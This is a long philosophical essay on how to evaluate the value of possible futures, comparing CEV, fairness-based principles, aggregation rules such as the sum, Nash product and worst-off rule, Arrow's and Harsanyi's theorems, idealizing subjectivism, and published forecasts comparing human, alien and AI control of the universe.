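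Yudkowsky can reply to someone who trusts her own group that the al-Qaeda programmers are just as confident in their clerics, so her confidence doesn't show that she is right. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't settle who should be included. She may have evidence about her group that they don't have about theirs. She could also idealize only her own views. If she ought to care about everyone else's wishes, she should discover that when she reflects, so it is hard to see what she gains, by her own standards, from including everyone at the start.

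The argument is much stronger when rival projects can make a deal in advance. Arbital describes Alice and Bob, who expect their idealized values to differ but don't yet know what either set will recommend. Alice can't easily persuade Carol that an AI should follow Alice's values rather than Bob's, because Carol has no reason to think Alice's are closer to her own. Including everyone's values is an obvious compromise, and gives them all less reason to fight over the AI.

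However, a deal that prevents fighting needn't give everyone equal weight. In a comment on the Arbital page, one critic points out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. If nobody is to gain by breaking the deal, powerful people may need more weight, which most people wouldn't call fair. So a standard based on what rivals would accept may differ from one based on treating people as equals, even though CEV's defenders often appeal to both.

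### Fair principles among people who disagree

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) gives a more developed argument from fairness. He thinks the central task is to find principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can accept, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He doubts that any current theory contains the whole truth. Even if one did, its supporters probably couldn't convince everyone by evidence and argument alone, because reasonable people have different beliefs about how to live, which the political philosopher John Rawls called "the fact of reasonable pluralism". An AI built on a single moral doctrine would therefore impose that doctrine on people who reject it, and this could become domination if the technology were powerful enough.

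Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are his best example, since some people support them because life is sacred and others because they promote welfare. But the most widely supported rights mostly forbid things and give little guidance about what to aim for. Agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they mean and how to apply them. Africa, Central Asia and Latin America were also underrepresented.

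Another way to choose principles is from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people don't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would probably require AI to be safe and perhaps want opportunities for human control. They might also oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version of that principle, AI must bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people. The last approach is to add up individual views, or let people arrive at principles through voting and debate.

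CEV and Gabriel's approach differ in how much they change people's views. CEV could endorse something that most people now reject, if they would accept it on reflection. Gabriel wants principles that people can endorse on reflection while keeping their different moral beliefs. He also points out that people can be informed and rational in the ordinary sense and still want to harm themselves or others, so merely informed preferences may need limits.

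Gabriel's argument is about how to govern AI, and it doesn't straightforwardly give us a way to score the whole future. A controller could respect everyone's human rights and still use 20 billion galaxies for monuments. His concern about domination would also apply to a controller whose values happened to be correct, so someone can object to that controller's rule without claiming that it loses much value.

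### Who counts

Gabriel reports that adding up views can't settle who has standing, how to measure their views or how to combine them. An evaluator has to answer those questions before the standard can give a score.

Arbital counts every human alive today and leaves out animals. If people would decide on reflection that animals matter, counting their idealized views will protect animals anyway. If they wouldn't, including animals from the start may build in a mistake, and animals' idealized preferences might be very strange. But as Arbital acknowledges, the same reasoning would justify counting only the people who build the AI, because their idealized views will include concern for everyone else if they ought to have it.

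Arbital also argues that living humans can protest or withdraw their support, whereas animals and the dead can't. This helps explain who needs to be part of a political deal, but not why a pig's suffering should affect the score only if some human cares about it. Infants and uncontacted tribes can't protest about an AI project either, yet Arbital includes them, partly because ignoring powerless living people seems especially unfair and partly to keep the boundary simple.

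Whether to count future people is a harder problem. If only people alive today count, their concern for their descendants gives future people some indirect weight, but Gabriel expects that concern to weaken for people in the distant future. In a civilization that lasts for millions of years, nearly everyone who ever lives would then have no direct say in its score. Counting future people also creates a problem, because which people exist depends on which future happens. A controller could create a trillion digital minds that adore him and would still adore him on reflection. If everyone who ever exists counts equally, today's eight billion people would have less than 1% of the total weight, and the controller's future would score highly because he created most of the minds that judge it.

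Limiting the list to people alive today prevents this, but it also leaves out a trillion digital minds that the controller tortures. Their suffering then affects the score only if people alive today would care about it.

### How to compare strengths of preference

The 0-to-1 scale built from gambles measures how strongly one person prefers some futures to others, but not whether Ann's preferences are stronger than Ben's. Even if both knew every relevant fact and had reflected for centuries, the evaluator would still need a common unit to compare their preferences.

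She could give everyone the same range, so that each person's best feasible future scores 1 by that person's idealized values. This treats people equally in one sense, but it assumes that they all have the same amount at stake. Ben may be nearly indifferent between the feasible futures, while Ann cares a great deal about which one happens. The choice of range matters a lot when some people have satiable values and others have linear ones. The first good galaxy could raise the score of someone with satiable values from 0 to nearly 1, while it raises the score of someone with linear values by about one 20-billionth.

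She could instead measure the intensity of people's feelings. This would favour emotional people over calm ones, and someone could gain influence by creating minds with extremely intense feelings. Yudkowsky suggests that a wish should count for more when "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy" support it, but the two may support opposing wishes. His claim that 10% of people might outweigh 60% also requires a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. If strengths add up, the minority's preferences must be, on average, more than six times as strong as the majority's, and nobody can tell whether they are without a common unit.

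Under a third method, everyone gets equal influence and can concentrate it on the issues they care about most. Arbital discusses a "parliamentary model" that works this way, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom originally proposed for weighing rival moral theories. The model uses a rule about bargaining power instead of comparing how strongly people feel, so its result depends on what happens if bargaining fails.

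### The sum, the product and the worst-off

Suppose that the evaluator has decided who counts and has a score for each of them, from u₁ to uₙ. For futures that nobody considers worse than extinction, three common ways to combine the scores are:

Sum: (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Nash product: (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

Worst-off: the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

Dividing the sum by n, or taking the nth root of the product, keeps the result between 0 and 1 without changing how each rule ranks these futures. The product is named after John Nash, whose solution to the bargaining problem multiplies people's gains over what they would get without an agreement.

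Suppose Ann and Ben are the only people who count. One future scores 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Ben, and another scores 0.4 for each. The first future has the higher sum (1.0 against 0.8). The second has the higher product (0.16 against 0.09) and also ranks higher under the worst-off rule (0.4 against 0.1).

The sum doesn't depend on who gets the value, but for a given sum, the product is higher when value is spread more evenly. Raising one person's score from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only an eighth. The product also partly avoids the problem of comparing value between people. If Ann's scores are all multiplied by 1,000, every future's product is multiplied by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. But the product depends heavily on where each person's zero is, and it breaks down for futures that some people consider worse than extinction,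 since two scores of −1 multiply to give +1.

The product and worst-off rules also give a lot of power to people who are hard to please. If one person out of eight billion gives every feasible future a score of 0, then every feasible future also scores 0 under both rules.

Whichever rule the evaluator uses, she may need to rescale the result, because no feasible future suits everyone perfectly. If the best feasible future by the combined standard has an average score of 0.6, a future with an average score of 0.3 captures half of the attainable value.

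### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An evaluator might avoid comparing the strength of people's preferences by using only their rankings. Kenneth Arrow studied this problem in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). A review reprinted in *Selected Mathematical Reviews* (2022) describes his question as how to get a "social ordering" of the alternatives from each individual's ranking.

Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose that three equally large groups rank a universe of cities, one of wilderness and one of bliss. The first group prefers cities, then wilderness, then bliss. The second prefers wilderness, then bliss, then cities, and the third prefers bliss, then cities, then wilderness. Two-thirds of people prefer cities to wilderness, two-thirds prefer wilderness to bliss, and two-thirds prefer bliss to cities, so every future loses a majority vote to another one.

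Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a finite group of at least two people ranks at least three alternatives, and a rule combines their rankings into one. Arrow required the combined ranking to be complete and transitive, whatever complete and transitive rankings people start with. If everyone prefers one alternative to another, the combined ranking must place it higher. The order of any two alternatives must also depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that the only rules meeting these conditions are dictatorial, meaning that there is one person whose strict preferences always prevail.

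This "dictator" needn't govern anyone, because the term describes a feature of the rule. But such a standard would score every future by one person's values, even though it is meant to combine everyone's.

Idealization doesn't by itself avoid Arrow's theorem, because well-informed people can have rankings as opposed as those of the three groups. It would help if reflection removed enough disagreement to prevent the patterns that cause the problem. Otherwise the evaluator has to give up a condition or use more information than rankings contain. The sum and the worst-off rule use scores that can be compared between people, while the product uses a fixed zero for each person. The theorem shows why an evaluator can't get a reasonable score from everyone's rankings without making further judgments, but it doesn't show that a combined standard is impossible.

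### What Harsanyi's theorem supports

John Harsanyi's theorem, from 1955, favours the sum. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences over prospects (outcomes with probabilities attached) satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory, that the combined ranking satisfies them too, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. He also assumed that if every person is indifferent between two prospects, the combined ranking is indifferent as well. It follows that the combined score is a weighted sum of individual scores, plus a constant:

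W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + c

If two prospects have the same expected score for each person, everyone is indifferent between them, so their combined scores must be equal. The combined score therefore depends only on the list of individual expected scores. An even gamble between two prospects gives each person an expected score halfway between their scores for the two prospects, and the combined score must also be halfway. The same reasoning applies to uneven odds, and only a weighted sum plus a constant meets this requirement. To make all the weights positive, Harsanyi's defenders also assume that a prospect is better if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

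The theorem creates a problem for the other two rules. Suppose one future scores 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, a second scores 0 for Ann and 1 for Ben, and a third scores 0.4 for both. Ann and Ben each prefer an even gamble between the first two futures to having the third for certain, because the gamble gives each of them an expected score of 0.5. But the product and the worst-off rule both give 0 to the first two futures and 0.4 to the third. If the evaluator scores outcomes first and then averages, she overrides what both people want. If she instead applies either rule to Ann's and Ben's expected scores, the gamble scores 0.5 even though each of its possible outcomes scores 0. That violates independence, one of the conditions the 0-to-1 scale relies on.

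Someone who values fair chances may accept that violation. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't prove them wrong, because it assumes independence.

It also doesn't show that people should count equally. A sum that gives Ann 1,000 times Ben's weight satisfies all the conditions, so the evaluator still has to compare people to choose the weights. Critics also point out that scores derived from gambles may not measure how much good a future does someone. The assumption of shared probabilities is strong for real people but less of a problem here, because people who had learned the relevant facts would presumably agree on more probabilities.

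### When the combined view harms someone

Yudkowsky accepts that CEV could go badly wrong. If 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc and 20% another, the 80% might vote to exclude the 20%, or to make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too. One questioner wanted some rights protected whatever the majority thought. Yudkowsky replied that somebody has to tell the AI what those rights are, and that a programmer who wrote them in would be taking over the world. If he wrote down ten rights himself, he would expect to get at least three wrong. He guesses that humanity's combined wish would add a bill of rights anyway.

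Another worry is that a small minority could harm everyone else. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) examines the parliamentary model, in which each person has a delegate and the delegates bargain as if a random vote would decide the outcome. If a few fanatics sincerely want everyone else, the "heretics", to suffer as much as possible, their delegates would trade a small chance of imposing the maximum punishment for a high probability of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates would accept, because even a small chance of the maximum punishment is worse. But the lesser punishment can itself be horrific, since a superintelligence can always think of a far worse one.

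Yudkowsky conceded the point in a 2023 note on the Arbital page. In his illustration, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99% would choose heaven, the random vote is worth this much to each of them:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would be better off with nothing, so the 1% can demand that all resources be used their way in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this is reason enough not to start the bargaining from a random vote.

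A simple sum isn't vulnerable to that threat, but it can justify harm for a different reason. If eight billion people would each gain a millionth of a point from watching Steve suffer, their gains add up to 8,000 points, which outweighs Steve's loss even if his score falls to −100. The worst-off rule would forbid this if Steve ended up worse off than anyone would otherwise be.

Cederborg proposes to ignore any preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for his wellbeing or he would approve of counting it, and to do the same for everyone else. This removes the fanatics' threat and the crowd's pleasure in Steve's suffering. But it is hard to decide whom a preference is about. If Steve wants nobody to torture him, his preference is about himself but also about any would-be torturer, who might not approve of counting it. In practice, the rule needs some account of what counts as each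 person's own business, and people disagree about that too.

Cederborg accepts that an AI with this restriction would no longer simply do what a group wants. This is a serious problem for someone who thinks value consists in the combined view, because the restriction is meant to override that view. It is less of a problem for someone who appeals to fairness, since a fair procedure can reasonably protect the people who take part in it.

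Arbital suggests a different safeguard. The project's contributors would idealize their own combined view and use it only to accept or reject the result for everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's idealized views that would disregard others if given unchecked power. A second rejection would end the attempt. This might prevent an atrocity, but it also gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

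A minority can also lose what it values most without anyone wishing it harm. Arbital replies that strength of preference protects minorities. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that cares intensely about animals should be able to protect them. That works when the majority barely cares. Suppose instead that 10% of people would lose everything they value, going from 1 to 0, while 60% would each gain 0.2 and the rest would be unaffected. The minority's loss lowers the average by 0.1 and the majority's gain raises it by 0.12, so the change counts as an improvement.

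The product and the worst-off rule would both reject it, because they give 0 to any future in which somebody has nothing they value. They would protect the 10% just as strongly if those people most valued having nearly all the galaxies for monuments.

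## Judging by the evaluator's own values

An evaluator who thinks the monument-lovers deserve less protection than that could base her objection on moral truth, if there is any and she knows it, or on her own values. On one view, people's own values are all they have to go on when calling a future good or bad.

Nate Soares takes this view in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022), an essay that Rob Bensinger expanded from Soares's shorter draft. Soares thinks no value system is built into the universe, and that even if one were, its mere existence would give people no reason to follow it. He argues that when people call present human values flawed, they must be judging them by some other standard that human brains somehow point to. If he is right, an evaluator who adds up everyone's views, or who gives priority to the worst-off, is also acting on her own values.

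An evaluator who judges the future by her own values isn't necessarily selfish, because those values may mostly concern strangers, animals or beings who won't exist for a million years. Soares hopes that humanity will meet aliens and treat them well, even if they never return the kindness. He calls this broad concern for other minds "cosmopolitan" and thinks it is a human value even though it isn't only about humans.

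### What idealizing subjectivism claims

An evaluator who used only her present values could score futures fairly easily, but she could never be wrong about what matters. Many subjectivists therefore appeal to idealized values. Joe Carlsmith calls this view idealizing subjectivism and has treated it as roughly his best guess about the nature of value. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it, such as wanting or endorsing it, after some process of idealization.

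A moral realist may expect a fully informed person to value kindness, because she would see that it is good. An idealizing subjectivist instead thinks kindness is good, relative to her, because she would value it. "Relative to her" means that its value gives her reasons to act, though it may give other people none.

The view is attractive partly because it needs no facts about value beyond facts about people's attitudes. It also ties value to what can motivate people, unlike a theory on which a knave can know exactly what is just and not care. And it explains how people can be mistaken. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to charity instead if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't.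 An evaluator can likewise suspect that her first reaction to a universe of happiness machines is wrong, without believing in moral truth.

The drawback is that some people could want terrible things without making any mistake. Carlsmith accepts that this may be true of someone who coherently wants as much suffering as possible. The evaluator can still score that person's ideal future far below 0 because she uses her own values, but she can't correctly say that he has overlooked something.

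### Why idealize at all

Philosophers disagree about whether subjectivists have any good reason to prefer idealized desires to actual ones. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answers an objection from David Enoch, who compares idealizing desires to maintaining a watch. Cleaning a watch and charging its battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a dirty watch would be as good as a clean one. Enoch thinks actual desires are the natural choice for subjectivists, but people often want things that do them no good. Idealized desires give more plausible answers, but he thinks the obvious reason to trust them is that they track a value that was already there, which subjectivists deny.

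Sobel replies that information shows people what their options would really be like. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream might include cleaning the palate between flavours and varying their order. The testers do this so that the taster's preferences respond to the flavours themselves and not to a trace of toothpaste. They needn't think that one flavour is best whatever the taster likes.

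This is a good answer to Enoch, but it supports only some kinds of idealization. Sobel writes about what is good for a person, though he thinks the argument extends to reasons for action. An evaluator of whole futures could find out what it would be like to live in a distant galaxy, which is like tasting the ice cream. But she still wouldn't know whether a second galaxy full of such lives adds as much value as the first. A person with linear values and a person with satiable values could know every detail of those lives and still disagree about that.

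Sobel also mentions a common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealized person would want. So an evaluator who uses her idealized values to score a controller's future at 0.05 is predicting how she would react after a process she has never been through.

### Many idealized selves and no neutral way to choose

The main difficulty Carlsmith raises is that there are many ways to idealize a person, and they may lead to different values. He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in one identifiable place in its software. Someone could make Clippy cleverer and then check that its goal was still the same. Human desires, habits and intuitions are too tangled for such a check. Idealization is supposed to produce a person's values from them, so there is no earlier list of those values to compare with the result.

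Carlsmith would need a vastly larger mind to have full information, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world in which light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines that are computing something the present Joe can't understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness but probably not conscious, and that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may have become an alien whose opinions the present Joe has no reason to share. A realist could ask which of them is right about value, but a subjectivist can't appeal to a truth about value that is independent of attitudes.

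The same problem arises with more ordinary influences. Suppose that a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do this to her would call it brainwashing now, but after reading the novel she would say that it had opened her eyes. To work out what her idealized self would value, someone has to decide whether that self has read the novel.

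Giving someone full information looks like the most neutral way to idealize them. It would certainly help Alfred, who is wrong about a fact, but it wouldn't do much for Harriet, who may already know everything relevant and have two conflicting desires. The order in which people learn things might also affect what they end up wanting. And one of the ideas that draws people to subjectivism is that facts can't determine what people should want for its own sake. If that's right, learning all the facts won't settle what they should want.

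The evaluator could instead use whichever process she now prefers, but she may be torn about that too. It also isn't clear why Harriet's wish to be rid of her cruel desire should override that desire, when both are her own attitudes. And if people can't be wrong about how to reflect, a controller who allows only reflection that preserves his religion has idealized himself correctly.

The evaluator might ask which idealization process she would prefer after being idealized, but this is circular, because she needs a process before she can answer. A process also isn't justified just because it leads people to approve of it, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might be very grateful for the brainwashing. Making the process longer doesn't help much either. If ten copies of her think for a thousand years, she can still ask why it wasn't a hundred copies for a million years.

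These problems matter less if most reasonable processes agree. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would try to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as they could, so he can be fairly sure that doing either would be a mistake for him. An evaluator can be equally sure about some futures. But suppose she considers 100 processes that all seem acceptable to her. After 60 of them she would give a galaxy-filling human civilization 0.9, and after the other 40 she would give it 0.05, because she had come to want something much stranger. The average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.56, which makes the future mostly great. If she divided the processes up differently, so that the proportions were reversed, the average would be 0.39. She might learn where each process leads from more evidence about her psychology, but that evidence wouldn't determine how much each process should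 count.

Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to choose. He treats his hypothetical selves as advisers whom he can follow or ignore, so his view is closer to existentialism than to a poor substitute for realism. He describes a friend who was upset that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject both that self and the process that produced it. One reader added that how much someone should defer depends on how settled her values are. Someone with few firm convictions has little to lose by adopting whatever reflection recommends, but if her convictions are strong, she might give up something she thinks worth fighting for.

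If this is right, the evaluator's score for a very strange future partly reflects a decision about what kind of person to become, so she can't treat it purely as an estimate, even of something about herself.

### Forecasts that leave the standard open

People who forecast the value of the future often don't name a standard. Soares sorts outcomes into bins and gives rough odds for them under several scenarios. A "strong utopia" realizes at least 95% of the future's potential value. A "weak utopia" falls short of that but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilizations. If humanity somehow never builds superintelligence, and no aliens or alien AI ever take over, his odds work out to about 14% for a strong utopia and 68% for a weak one.

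A reader stopped partway through giving his forecasts because he didn't know what "value" meant. He guessed it meant the average of humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and asked whether he should use his own values instead. He also complained that such a forecast combines two questions, what the right standard would favour and how likely people are to achieve it, without leaving room to discuss either.

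Bensinger replied that the essay hadn't specified CEV or any other account of value at that point, so the reader should use his own conception of what makes an outcome good. But Bensinger predicted that idealizing his values alone would give the same ultimate answers as idealizing everyone's. His reasons were that his idealized self would probably choose to take everyone else's views into account, and that his selfish desires would be satisfied almost immediately, leaving nearly all the resources for the welfare of other minds.

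For someone like that, the evaluator's own values and everyone's combined views lead to the same standard, though whether many people are like that is a separate question. But the combined view has authority for him only because he cares about what others want. Someone who didn't care could hear the same argument and have no reason to adopt the combined view.

In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt gave another set of percentages in a discussion with Barnett (2023) about the argument that AI threatens humanity's survival or long-term potential. Greenblatt said he would be reasonably happy to turn the universe over to aliens, which he thought would achieve perhaps 50–90% of the value of human control. His figure for AI systems that had seized power was 10–30%. A footnote makes it fairly clear that he was judging by his own values. He explains there that when he asks what he values for its own sake, he means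 what his own CEV would want, and how to handle his uncertainty about that. He also said that he had low confidence about many of these moral questions and had spent about one day thinking about how AI takeover compares with human control.

Greenblatt's reasons are largely about facts. He worries that aliens might be sadistic or lack empathy. He expects AI systems that take over to do worse than aliens, partly because a successful takeover is evidence that their creators failed to give them the intended values. Barnett found the ranking bizarre. He argued that AI systems learn from human data and that people will try to align them with human values, whereas nothing comparable pushes aliens towards values like ours. Evidence could in principle settle this disagreement about what aliens and AI systems would be like.

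Barnett then offered his own percentages, though he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers. He gave aligned AI 100% if people built it tomorrow and 50% if they built it in a hundred years. He gave unaligned AI 15% for tomorrow and 25% for a hundred years from now. Another participant was surprised by the fall from 100% to 50%, since a simple calculation of total utility would put the later date very close to 100%. Barnett explained that he cares less about humanity as a species than about the people who exist now, their communities and relationships, their present values, and sentient beings with good lives. Much of that will be gone in a century. Someone who cares only about how well the galaxies are eventually used could accept all the same facts and still think a century's delay loses almost no value.

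Barnett's 15% for unaligned AI tomorrow falls within Greenblatt's range of 10–30%, but they don't necessarily agree, because their percentages are measured against different maximums. Soares guesses that random aliens would lose "orders of magnitude" of value even compared with humans who never built superintelligence, which is far from 50–90%. The gap may come partly from different beliefs about aliens and partly from different values, but the estimates alone don't show how much comes from each. It would help if each of them also scored the same futures by the other's values.

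### The controller, the outsider and the people he made

When someone controls nearly everything, his future will usually score close to 1 by his own standard, because he can direct almost all the resources towards what he values. It could score lower if he fails to carry out his plans, or if his present values differ from his idealized ones. For example, he might fill the galaxies with monuments that he would have found pointless after more thought. That future would score close to 1 by his present values but close to 0 by his idealized values.

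Other people learn very little from even a genuine score of 1, because almost any competent controller would get one. A ruler who wanted monuments would get 1 by building them, and one who wanted as much suffering as possible would get 1 by causing it. So the score can't help anyone else decide which ruler would be better. It mainly shows that the controller got what he wanted, which other people could have predicted when he took power.

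An outsider scores the same futures by her own values. She might give the monuments 0 and the suffering a large negative number, even if she is an old friend who shares his opinions about schools and taxes. Their agreement on those issues is weak evidence that they would agree about what to do with galaxies. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the worry that people who broadly agree about what is good in the present world could, with much more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic.

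Inhabitants who grew up without the controller's interference may give his future any score, but those he designed to approve of it will score it close to 1, and may still do so after reflection.

The outsider may want to dismiss their approval as manipulation. Carlsmith considers testing for this by asking whether the process that changed someone's mind would have worked just as well for any other message. If the controller could have made the inhabitants love monuments, helium or pain equally easily, their love of monuments looks suspect. But people also become attached to their home town and family, and would have become just as attached to different ones. The outsider probably doesn't want to dismiss her love of her own family for that reason.

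She doesn't need a neutral test, however. If she cares about people forming their values freely, she can mark the future down because the controller designed everyone in it to approve. If she mainly cares that people get what they want, she may have to give him some credit. In a comment in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett writes that he would see value in satisfying an advanced AI's preferences "for their own sake" even if he strongly disagreed with its values. An evaluator who felt the same about designed minds would have to count their satisfaction, even if she disliked how it came about. In either case, the inhabitants' near-perfect scores affect hers only as much as her own values allow.

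### Whether she should want control for herself

This standard seems to have the uncomfortable consequence that the evaluator should want to control everything herself. If a single controller can get close to 1 by his own values, then she could get close to 1 by hers as the controller. Under anyone else, or in a shared future, people with other values would use some of the resources in ways she thinks worse.

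She could want this without trusting her current opinions, because she could use her power to reflect or to let someone wiser decide. Greenblatt similarly argues that, from the point of view of someone in sole control, thinking carefully about whom to defer to is better than deferring more or less arbitrarily. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* applies the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. Soares had suggested that meeting aliens might be good even though humans would then control less of the universe. The commenter answers that if humans controlled all of it, they could decide how many alien minds there should be and choose friendlier aliens than the ones they would happen to meet.

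The conclusion is only about which future she would prefer if she could simply choose it. Whether she should try to seize power also depends on her chance of succeeding and the damage she might do on the way. Even the preference assumes that power wouldn't change her. After a thousand years with nobody able to contradict her, she might hold different values from those she would have reached in ordinary company, and she has no neutral way to decide which are really hers. If she now trusts the values she would reach in ordinary company, a future that her later self scores at 1 might deserve a much lower score.

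Everyone else can reason in the same way, so the monument-builder and every other would-be ruler have just as good a reason to want control as she does. This doesn't make her reasoning inconsistent, because a subjectivist expects different people to have reasons to want different things. The monument-builder's confidence also gives her little reason to doubt herself. If there were a moral truth, his disagreement might be evidence that she had missed it, but he isn't an authority on what she would value after reflection.

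The reply does show that her argument can't persuade anyone else. Yudkowsky's Dennis, who thought he should own the world, had the same problem. If she tells people that the monument-builder's rule would capture only 5% of the attainable value, those who don't share her values can fairly ask why they should care. If everyone acts on the argument, they will fight over control, so they have the same reason as rival AI projects to make a deal in advance.

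The other reply is that the evaluator's own values may include respect for other people's values. Barnett strongly rejects many people's values, but he respects their autonomy and doesn't want to deny them their legal rights. He would be happy to give human children some control of the future even if they didn't share his exact values, and he thinks much the same about unaligned AI.

How well this reply works depends on what she respects. If she only wants other people to get what they want, she could take control and give it to them. She might even do this better than they could, because nobody could stop her from helping. This is close to the commenter's argument about aliens, and she would still have her reason for wanting control.

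But if the evaluator thinks other people should decide for themselves, her control makes the future worse by her own standard. If she can take back a galaxy she has lent to someone, it isn't really theirs to decide about. Soares suggests that much of the value of alien civilizations might come from their getting a fair share of the universe. A human ruler who owned everything wouldn't achieve that by creating some friendly aliens. An evaluator with these values might score a shared future higher than her own rule, even though other people would use their galaxies in ways she found worthless.

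Respect of this kind usually has limits, which the evaluator also sets by her own values. Soares would protect a weaker species from aliens who wanted to wipe it out, and he wouldn't weaken his compassion to compromise with aliens who had none. He also thinks that if humans had three times as much of the universe as their alien neighbours, they probably shouldn't give away a third of their stars to make the shares equal.

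Some people may think they owe others only a tiny share of the universe's resources. Greenblatt thinks one trillionth of all resources would easily be enough to let every human live as long as they wanted and to give human civilization some basic continuity, though he is sympathetic to using as much as a thousandth. An evaluator who thought respect required no more than this could give everyone else that thousandth outright and still want to decide what happened to the other 99.9%.

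## The same futures scored by each standard

Three evaluators may score the same division of the universe by different standards. One wants to decide what happens to 99.9% of the resources, one adds up everyone's idealized views, and one judges by moral truth. A simple example, with round numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how far apart their scores can be.

There are 100 people and one unit of resources. In one future, a lottery picks a controller, who puts the whole unit to the use they think best. In the other, each person gets 1/100 of the unit and puts it to the use they think best, without trading. Everyone has already reflected, so they act on their idealized values. A future scores 0 for a person if none of the unit goes to that person's preferred use.

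Two versions of the example differ in how value grows with resources. In the linear version, a person whose preferred use gets a share x of the unit scores the future x. In the satiable version, a share of 1/100 is enough for a score of 1, and more adds nothing. The starting assumptions are that each person finds everyone else's preferred use worthless, and that a satiable controller keeps using the whole unit his own way even though he gains nothing from 99/100 of it.

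Most of the results follow from the fact that equal shares are the average of the 100 futures the lottery could produce, since each person's use gets everything in one of those futures and nothing in the other 99. If a standard's score rises in proportion to resources, the lottery's expected score therefore equals the score of equal shares. If the score rises quickly at first and then levels off (a concave curve), equal shares score higher.

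### When one view is right

Suppose that moral truth is the standard, and that k of the 100 people hold the right view and act on it. If the right view is linear, equal shares score k/100 for certain. The lottery has a k% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, so its expected score is also k/100.

Someone who judges the two futures only by their chance of being mostly great will rank the lottery above equal shares for any k from 1 to 50. With k = 10, for example, the lottery has a 10% chance of being mostly great, while equal shares score 0.1 and have no chance. At k = 51 the order reverses, because equal shares are then certain to be mostly great and the lottery has only a 51% chance.

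The evaluator should use expected value here because the 0-to-1 scale is built from gambles. With k = 10, the lottery offers a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and otherwise a future that scores the same as extinction. This lottery is exactly as good, by the right view, as the certain 0.1 from equal shares. The chance of passing 0.5 is still worth knowing, but it overrates the lottery when the right view is rare and underrates it when the right view is common.

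If the right view is satiable, the tie disappears. One person who holds it can satisfy it completely with 1/100 of the unit, so equal shares score 1 whenever k is at least 1, while the lottery's expected score is still k/100.

### Whether more powerholders help

The example can also test the argument from Forethought that a smaller group of powerholders is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view, and so less likely to bargain its way to a mostly-great future. Suppose the lottery has more winners, who divide the unit equally. The results for k = 10 are:

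| Powerholders | Chance that at least one holds the right view | Chance of a mostly-great future (linear) | Expected score (linear) | Expected score (satiable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 67% | 0.003% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 0.10 | 1 |

The premise is correct that a larger group is more likely to include someone with the right view. Here the chance rises from 10% to 100%. On a satiable view, the expected score also rises. On a linear view, the expected score stays the same because whoever holds the right view controls less in a larger group, and the chance of a mostly-great future falls to zero.

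A reader, OscarD, made nearly the same point when MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) summarised the essay in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*. OscarD agreed with the conclusion but thought the stated reason might be wrong. A small random group is more likely to contain nobody with the right values, but also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of such people, so a smaller group only increases the variance. That is bad in expectation if value is a concave function of the share of power held by people with the right values, for example if 10% of power is less than ten times as good as 1%. MacAskill replied, "Yes, this was meant to be the argument".

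So the argument needs a reason for the curve to level off. The right view might be satiable, or, if it is linear, trade can have the same effect. Suppose one person holds a linear right view, and the other 99 each need only 1/1000 of the unit. With equal shares, the 99 have far more than they can use, and they would sell the surplus for a small favour, such as a better location or earlier delivery. The person with the right view could end up with as much as 0.901 of the unit. If a lottery had put one of the 99 in charge, the person with the right view would have had nothing to offer, and the surplus would have gone to waste. The lottery's expected score is 0.01.

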